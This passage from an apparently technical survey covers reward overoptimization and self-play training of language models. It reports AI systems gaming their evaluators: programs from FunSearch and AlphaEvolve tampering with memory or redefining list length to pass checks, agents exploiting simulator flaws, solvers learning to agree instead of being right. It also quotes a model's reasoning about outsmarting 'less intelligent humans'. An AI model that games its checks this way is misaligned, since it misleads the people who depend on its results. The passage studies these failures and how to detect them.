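KataGo lost to the ring attack even though all its training games were scored correctly by the rules. Outside games, the score usually comes from a stand-in for the world, such as a simulator, a learned model or a set of tests. A stronger search can then give worse results, because it finds more of the high scores, and some of the highest are mistakes.

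Suppose a scorer rates answers perfectly, with one exception. One answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns it a higher score than any other answer, although such answers are only average. A program draws some answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality follows a bell curve, and we measure it in standard deviations above the average, the results are:

| Answers drawn | Chance of drawing an overrated one | Average quality of the answer kept |
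|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

A search over 100 answers mostly finds good ones, but a search over 5,000 nearly always finds the scorer's mistake, and the result is hardly better than a single random answer. Someone who tested the scorer on 100 random answers would probably see no fault in it.

### An agent trained inside its own model of a game

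In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together the networks could simulate the game, and the agent, which had only 1,088 weights, trained entirely in that simulation.

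In early experiments the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such strategies usually lead to situations far from the recorded games, where the model's predictions are wrong. The agent could also read the predicting network's internal state, which made the model's errors easier to exploit.

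The second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into picking one. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at several temperatures and then tested each of them in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
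| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shot, whatever the agent did, so the agent got a nearly perfect score in the model without learning to dodge. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model less realistic but also made tricks that relied on a particular error less dependable. At 1.15, the agent beat the best published score of 820 in the real game, where random play scored 210, though its results varied a lot from game to game. At 1.30, it scored lower in the real game but played a less risky strategy, and its results varied much less.

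Anyone who chose the temperature by the score inside the model would have picked 0.10, the worst setting. Finding that 1.15 was better required playing the real game. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeatedly returning the agent to the real game, recording what happens and retraining the model. MuZero gets a similar correction because it plays its moves in the real game.

### Exploits in simulators that people wrote

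A simulator written by hand can have errors too, and self-play is good at finding them. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The agents got no reward for using these objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to block the entrances to their shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls.

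Later strategies relied on faults in the simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers as explaining that agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker could therefore climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle, which sent them through the wall. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders had picked up a wall and run away behind it forever.

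These wins were valid under the simulated rules, but the tricks would not work with real boxes. Playing against an improving opponent doesn't remove such exploits, because both teams play under the same faulty simulated physics and each can gain an advantage from its faults.

Dharna and colleagues also describe agents that fought small battles in StarCraft II. The agents' success rate rose during training, but they had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them act. Control of their units then passed to the game's built-in program, which fought fairly well.

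In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It passed the success check 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters, and the check accepted a nearby monster when it looked like the Oracle. Earlier, weaker methods had not found this trick, so a check that has worked for years may fail against a better search.

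### When an exploit is a discovery

An unexpected solution may be a discovery, or it may be an artefact of an error in the learned model or checker. It is a discovery if it still works when somebody tests it without relying on them.

The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched through simulated arrangements of optical equipment for new forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He gave it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons (particles of light) with three possible linked states, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program found an arrangement with 10, which looked impossible. After days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realized that the result was correct because the photons could all have come from either crystal, and this uncertainty about their origin added to the entanglement. A famous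 experiment in the early 1990s had used the same principle, which Krenn hadn't known. The result also led to a link between such experiments and graph theory, and several laboratories have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions.

A strategy can work in the real world and still be unwelcome. A controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils that had another purpose. The physicists had not thought this possible, but the coils put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that they asked the team never to use the strategy again. The score had left out this strain, which any engineer would have considered. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils.

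Testing on real hardware doesn't rule out artefacts either. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an evolutionary search that rearranged a physical circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency jumped about. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals happened to be steady for the two milliseconds that each test lasted, so the circuit would have failed a longer test.

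### How far to trust a reward model

The same thing happens with a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI once accidentally trained a language model for too long against a network that scored how positive a text was. According to Dharna and colleagues, the model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing a proxy for too long lowers the true score. Since human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained much smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then drew $n$ answers to each question, kept the one that the proxy ranked highest, and checked its gold score.

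To compare different values of $n$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers' distribution is from the original model's. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw, all values of $u$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, while for the best of $n$ their density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the chosen answers:

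$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the change in the gold score followed the law

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, then falls. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, it would peak at about 150 answers, and after about 24 million it would be no better than for a single answer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found $R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ instead.

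Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the proxy but didn't overoptimize it more.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise with the same variance as the true score, choosing an answer that the proxy scores two points higher would still raise the true score by one point on average, so the true score would never drop. The proxies must therefore have made other kinds of errors, perhaps rare but large ones like the overrated phrase.

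### What later work changed

Later work corrected the distance term and extended the law. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats $\log n-(n-1)/n$ as an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. The derivation of the exact formula assumes that no two answers tie, but a language model can give the same answer more than once. If it always gave the same answer, the true divergence would be 0 for any $n$.

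Some training methods learn directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods also lead to overoptimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results when they used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't solve the problem.

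Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the divergence, the largest possible gain in the true score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

Their proof treats the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. The best of $2M$ such draws is typically about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, so no method's expected gain can be much larger than that. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the limit $K$ in step with $\log M$, since a smaller limit wastes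 data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The rule fitted the peak scores closely, but when the comparisons contained random errors, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason in writing before giving a score with ones that only give the score. The reasoning models did better on fixed test sets but usually did worse when a language model trained against them. Some half-trained reward models were also better for training than the finished versions. Training leads to answers that exploit the particular reward model, and a test set collected beforehand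 may not include such answers.

All of these studies use another model's ratings to measure success. They show how a proxy's ratings diverge from a gold model's as optimization against the proxy increases, but people's ratings might diverge from the proxy's earlier or later than the gold model's do.

### The arithmetic of false finds

A checker that accepts or rejects each answer can still let wrong answers through, even though, unlike with a score, the search has nothing left to gain once an answer passes. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of attempts are right, 1,000 attempts contain 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. Of the 240 accepted answers, 83% are right.

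Now suppose that only 0.1% of attempts are right. In 100,000 attempts there are 100 right answers, and 4,995 of the 99,900 wrong ones pass. Only 2% of the accepted answers are right, although the checker has not changed. Making ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many right and wrong accepted answers, so the share would stay at 2%. False finds make up the largest share of accepted answers where good strategies are rarest, and searches for new strategies are likely to take place there.

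Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, and let the checker accept right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If a system makes $N$ attempts and submits a random one of those that pass, its chance of submitting a right answer is

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

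Here $s$ is the share of attempts that pass. As $N$ grows, the expression in brackets approaches 1 and $S_N$ approaches the ceiling $\tau p/s$. In the example:

| Attempts | 20% right: at least one is right | 20% right: system submits a right one | 0.1% right: at least one is right | 0.1% right: system submits a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 1% | 0.8% |
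| 100 | 100% | 83% | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83% | 63% | 2% |

Pass@k corresponds to the columns for "at least one is right", so it can be high even when the system almost always submits a wrong answer. Iyengar reports that, with enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

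For 90% of accepted answers to be right when $p$ is 0.1%, the checker can pass only about one wrong answer in 9,000. Three checkers that each pass 5% of wrong answers would almost achieve this together if their mistakes were independent, but they seldom are. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

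Taking more votes can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose each vote has a 90% chance of accepting a right answer, a 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the most deceptive third, and no chance of accepting any other wrong answer. If half of all answers are right, 78% of those that pass a single vote are right. A majority of very many votes would accept all the right answers and the whole deceptive third, so the share would fall to 75%.

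### Resampling until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for this ceiling in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write solutions until one passed the standard tests of a benchmark called HumanEval, then checked that solution against a much larger set of hidden tests. For weaker models, a larger share of the programs that passed the standard tests were wrong. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

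The formula predicts a lower ceiling for a weaker model even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass the tests, because a smaller share of the weaker model's programs are right. But Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass. This narrows the gap, though stronger models still tend to have higher ceilings.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a wrong program that passes does harm. The best number of attempts was then often below 10, even if computing cost nothing. Problems that still have no passing solution after several attempts tend to be hard, so the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong. If the harm outweighs the benefit of a correct program, it can be best not to use a weak model at all.

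Proof checkers are the exception, because when $f$ is 0 the ceiling is 100% however rare the right answers are. If the checker rejects some valid proofs, the search only needs more attempts. A search can therefore look for a proof even when almost every attempt fails, as long as the formal statement is the intended one.

### Loopholes in program evaluators

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that $f$ stays the same. Program search breaks both assumptions because it builds new programs from earlier ones that scored well, called parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program that cheats its evaluator can get an inflated score, dominate the choice of parents, and make the rest of the search meaningless. The paper adds a second check: a separate AI agent reads every program that passes the evaluator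 and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. The agent is also an imperfect checker, but a program must now pass both checks to become a parent.

FunSearch, which found the record cap set, also produced programs that cheated. Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs changed their input or returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Novikov thinks searching over programs is especially prone to this because a program can interfere with the machine that tests it.

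AlphaEvolve's users had similar trouble. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments and describes cheating as a frequent failure. In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list with its own definition of length. An automated critic checked for common loopholes before each experiment, but new ones still turned up during the runs. One user reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians usually ran a short experiment first, checked the output, closed the loopholes and started again.

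A search can also fit its evaluator too closely without any obvious cheating. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The new designs improved less on separate test data than their search scores suggested.

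## Language models that set their own problems

A language model that learns from checked answers needs a supply of problems, and in proposer–solver self-play it writes them itself. One copy of the model, the proposer (some papers call it the conjecturer or challenger), writes a problem. A verifier determines the correct answer, and another copy, the solver, makes several attempts. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems of useful difficulty, and then the cycle repeats.

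For example, the proposer writes a short program that doubles every second number in a list and adds up the results, and chooses the list 3, 1, 4, 1 as the input. A computer runs the program and gets 3 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11. The solver sees the program and the list, predicts the output eight times, and answers 11 three times. Those three attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0. The proposer doesn't need to know the answer, because running a program is automatic even when predicting its output takes some thought.

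### Rewarding useful difficulty

In chess, a copy of the program is automatically an opponent of the right strength. A proposer has no such guarantee and could write problems that are trivial or impossible. If all eight attempts at a problem get the same reward, training has no reason to prefer one attempt to another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, therefore give the proposer

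$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use $1-2\,|s-\tfrac12|$ instead, which is highest when $s$ is one half. With eight attempts, the two formulas give:

| Successful attempts | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
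| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver solves only once, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The second formula is better supported in theory, because results vary most when success and failure are equally likely. The same argument favours equal opponents in games. In practice the choice seems to matter little. When Chae and colleagues used the second formula in Zhao and colleagues' system, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

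Both formulas depend only on how often the solver succeeds, so a pointless problem can earn as much as an instructive one.

### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

Zhao and colleagues' system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a single model that both sets and solves the tasks. Each task consists of a Python program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever is missing. In deduction tasks it predicts the output, as in the example above. In abduction tasks it looks for an input that would produce a given output, and any such input counts as correct. In induction tasks it gets a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and has to write a program that also reproduces the other half.

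The proposer writes a program and an input, and a computer runs them. The task is valid only if the program finishes without errors, avoids certain packages that could do damage, and gives the same output when run twice. The first program in the pool returned its input. After that, each prompt included a few of the proposer's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

The table gives average test scores for two 7-billion-weight models before and after this training. It also includes the first model's standard instruction-tuned version and Open-Reasoner-Zero, a version that other researchers trained on 57,000 human-curated maths problems.

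| Model | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same, after self-play | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same, after self-play | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The self-trained coding model had the best overall score of any 7-billion-parameter model in the comparison, 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero still scored higher in maths.

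"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The base models had already learned Python and a lot of mathematics from human text, and much of the gain probably comes from using that knowledge better. Self-play brought the plain model to almost exactly the level of its instruction-tuned version. The gains also depended on the base model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, gained 3.2. Researchers disagree about whether self-play produces anything the base model could not already produce, as they do about other training with verifiers.

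The proposer's reward made surprisingly little difference. When only the solver learned, the plain model's overall score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8, perhaps because the new tasks were less varied.

The Llama version occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, including one about an aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight, even if they don't need human-written problems.

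### Board and card games played in text

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used games in which the rules determine a winner and a loser, instead of written problems. The model played both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game, writing out its reasoning before each move.

The two sides of a game may have unequal chances of winning, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the results for each side of each game, and train the model on the difference between the actual result and that average. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.3, for example, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its written thoughts shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

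With the correction, 400 training steps raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests of maths and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4, so the other two games added about one point. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7.

Training against a fixed opponent worked less well than self-play. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its test scores levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older copy of itself stayed between 50% and 53%, and its test scores kept improving.

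Training a language model on Kuhn poker can improve its maths scores. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These counts don't prove that the habits caused the higher scores, but they suggest that a model that already knows some algebra can learn habits such as working through cases from a game that contains no algebra. Models with more previous training gained less. An instruction-tuned Llama gained 2.0 points, and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4.

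### R-Zero and problems without an answer key

These two systems check answers by running a program or applying the rules of a game. Ordinary maths questions have no such check, so Huang and colleagues use the solver's most common answer as the label. The proposer and solver start from the same base model. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. In the proposer's reward, $s$ is the share of answers that match the label. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers match the label.

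That filter removes easy questions and many that make no sense. But it selects questions on which the vote is close, where the majority is more likely to be wrong.

After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths tests had risen from 42.6 to 49.1. When the questions came from an untrained proposer, the score reached only 45.0, so here the proposer's training made a large difference. With the trained proposer, the score dropped to 46.5 in the fourth round.

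The share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third, judged against GPT-4o's answers. A separate check with Gemini found a drop from 71% in the first round to 42% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels fully explain why the models got worse, because a model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-weight model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right. They suspect that training a model only on its own output also narrows what it can do. When a single model both set and solved the problems, its score peaked in the first round.

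### False diversity

R-Zero's penalty for repetition grows with the share of similarly worded questions in a batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that this penalty fell during training even though the questions were becoming more alike. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds without being penalised. It also compares only the wording. A question about chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs shares few words with one about 10 motorbikes and cars with 28 wheels, but both lead to the same pair of equations.

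Li and colleagues have another model translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and a further network turn the program into a list of numbers. Questions with similar lists probably need similar skills. The system keeps the lists from all rounds and adds a penalty of

$$\tfrac12\,[\,m-0.5\,]_+ \;+\; \tfrac12\,[\,\bar m-0.25\,]_+ .$$

Here $m$ is the similarity to the closest earlier question, $\bar m$ is the average similarity to all earlier questions, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. The first term discourages near-copies. The second discourages questions on topics that earlier rounds have covered heavily, even if no single earlier question is very close. About 30% of the solver's training material comes from earlier rounds, so that the solver doesn't lose old skills.

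With these changes the 4-billion-weight model kept improving for five rounds. Li and colleagues compare its maths average with those of the other methods:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | What settles the answer | Maths average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Running a program | 46.4 |
| SPIRAL | The rules of a game | 47.0 |
| R-Zero | A vote | 49.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | A vote | 50.7 |
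| R-Diverse, five rounds | A vote | 52.6 |

The comparison is unfair to the two systems that use verifiers, which appear to do worse than the two that use a vote. The voting systems, R-Zero and R-Diverse, practise on maths questions, while the verifier systems practise on programs and games. R-Diverse also uses two outside models to judge which questions are alike.

### Why the proposer's problems stop helping

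Checking every answer with a proof checker doesn't keep the problems useful either. Bailey, Wen and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) by training for much longer than earlier studies. They tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 formal maths problems in Lean with a 7-billion-weight model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In each round the solver made eight attempts at every problem. For each problem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a related but simpler theorem, and the solver tried that too. Lean checked all the proofs.

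When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, its theorems slowly degenerated. After about four million outputs, it began to write long, convoluted statements. The share whose conclusion contained "or" rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three, so a proposer can hide one provable claim among several distractions, and the solver will succeed only now and then. The reward formula scores such a theorem as usefully difficult, and Lean checks only whether the proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth proving. The solver therefore mostly gets practice at untangling strange sentences.

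Bailey and colleagues add a third copy of the model, the guide, which rates each new theorem. The proposer's reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0 if all attempts fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch, and $1-s$ otherwise. For $R_{\text{guide}}$, the guide gives up to 5 points for relevance to the unsolved problem, scores the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and notes whether there are unnecessary assumptions (1) or not (0). The rating is then

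$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\big),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 always gives 0. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts. If its relevance is 4, its conclusion is simple and it has no unnecessary assumptions, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, before the program rescales all the rewards in the batch. A tangle of unrelated "or" clauses with the same success rate gets 0.75 × 0 = 0. If the program added the two scores instead, the tangle would still earn something for being difficult.

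With the guide, the theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the original problems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved so far and estimated that it would level off 7% higher than with reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. After 6.3 million outputs, the small model had solved more of the problems than a version with 671 billion weights did with four attempts at each (its pass@4). The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on these problems and had produced about 1,900 outputs for each. It still shows that long training can make up for a large difference in size.

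The guide accounts for a small part of this gain. Without it, the estimated final level was 65.5% instead of 67.1%, a difference only slightly larger than the fit's 1.1-point uncertainty. Showing the proposer an unsolved target problem mattered far more. A proposer that saw no target and had no guide produced many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that saw the targets but didn't learn, as in AlphaProof, helped only until the solver had mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote.

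People therefore still gave this system its direction. They supplied the 3,323 targets. They also looked at the theorems from a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them, and wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down theorems with those faults. The guide doesn't learn during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require one that does.

The solver can also stall the process. When it was trained with CISPO, a common reinforcement learning method, its answers soon became so uniform that it solved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer then got no reward and stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time.

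Wei Liu and colleagues (2026) state a general condition for self-play in the title of their paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. Bailey and colleagues' run without the guide illustrates why the information gain must be "learnable". The solver received more solvable theorems than in the run with the guide but made less progress on the targets.

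### What the data gate does

Some self-play runs get worse instead of levelling off. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) traced this to the data gate, the filter that decides which self-written problems enter the training pool. As in the opening example, the proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. With the gate on, a problem enters the pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice, while with the gate off, any problem in a readable format gets in.

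They combined the gate with different rewards. A solver's answer $a_i$ could earn 1 for matching the output of the executed program and 0 otherwise, or it could earn a self-consistency reward, the share of the solver's $n=16$ answers that agree with it:

$$R(a_i) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they aren't. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight further attempts. Success meant matching either the executed output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed. Pu and colleagues tested seven combinations with Qwen3-4B-Base, on Python and on a small artificial language:

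| Gate | Standard for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Executed output | Executed output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Executed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executed output | Executed output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Executed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
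| Off | Executed output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run that used the gate learned, and every run without it ended near zero, whatever the rewards. The runs without a gate failed in two ways. In one of them, the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers and learned to give the same answer every time, which earns the full reward whether or not the answer is right. Bad tasks make this easier, because agreement is the simplest thing to achieve on an ambiguous program. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its accuracy was close to 0.

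When the solver's reward came from executed outputs, the pool filled with programs whose output isn't fixed. The output might depend, for example, on the arbitrary order in which Python prints a set or on how it displays a decimal number. A correct prediction could then be marked wrong, so the reward gave the solver very little information.

The artificial language separates these two causes. It has 15 operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one, and every valid program gives exactly one whole number, so there are no ambiguous programs for the gate to remove. Solvers that learned from executed outputs therefore stayed near their starting level even without the gate, but solvers that learned from agreement still got worse.

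Pu and colleagues also report what they call the grounded proposer paradox. Without the gate, a solver that learned from agreement collapsed faster in Python if its proposer had access to the executed outputs. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver reaches a shared answer more quickly, so it learns sooner to agree rather than to be correct. The evidence is a difference in speed between two configurations that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run whose proposer had access to the outputs ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

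Unlike Zhao and colleagues' formula, none of the proposer's rewards in this experiment excluded impossible problems. A task that the solver always failed earned the full reward, so when the proposer's own claimed output was treated as the correct answer, the proposer could earn that reward by claiming a wrong output. The results therefore don't show whether a better reward could at least delay the collapse.

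### Letting some bad tasks through

To see how strict the gate has to be, Pu and colleagues let each failing task through with a fixed probability. They used the configuration in which neither reward depends on executed outputs:

| Chance that a failing task gets in | Accuracy late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

These percentages are the share of failing tasks that get through the gate, so the share of bad tasks in the pool also depends on how many of the proposer's tasks fail. A 40% leak makes 29% of the pool bad if half of the tasks fail the check, and 78% if nine in ten do. A proposer that drifts towards failing programs can therefore make the pool worse even though the gate stays the same. According to one theoretical result, learning from a fixed set of problems is possible at any leak below 100%. Pu and colleagues think self-play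 is more fragile because bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next.

Some early damage did not show up in accuracy on the test task. At a 5% leak, that accuracy had hardly changed, but the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. A broader test was even less sensitive. At a 40% leak, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, yet it still scored slightly above its starting level on the broader test.

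A small leak introduced partway through training could also do harm. One run used the strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak. It kept up with the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the harmless 5% leak from the start. Pu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could be due to chance.

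The strict gate prevented collapse but didn't sustain learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and the solver mostly repeated old tasks until it had nothing left to learn from them. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

The reward has no access to ground truth, but the gate checks programs by executing them. It runs each one twice and admits only those with a definite answer. The paper describes this gate as sufficient for stability even with such a reward. Agreement can work well on the admitted programs because correct predictions coincide while mistakes tend to differ. If four of sixteen answers are right and the other twelve are all different, each right answer earns 4/16 and each wrong one 1/16. The score of 0.67 shows that a model can learn from its own agreement on problems a computer has vetted, but it is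 not evidence that self-play can work without a verifier.

### Problems from outside documents

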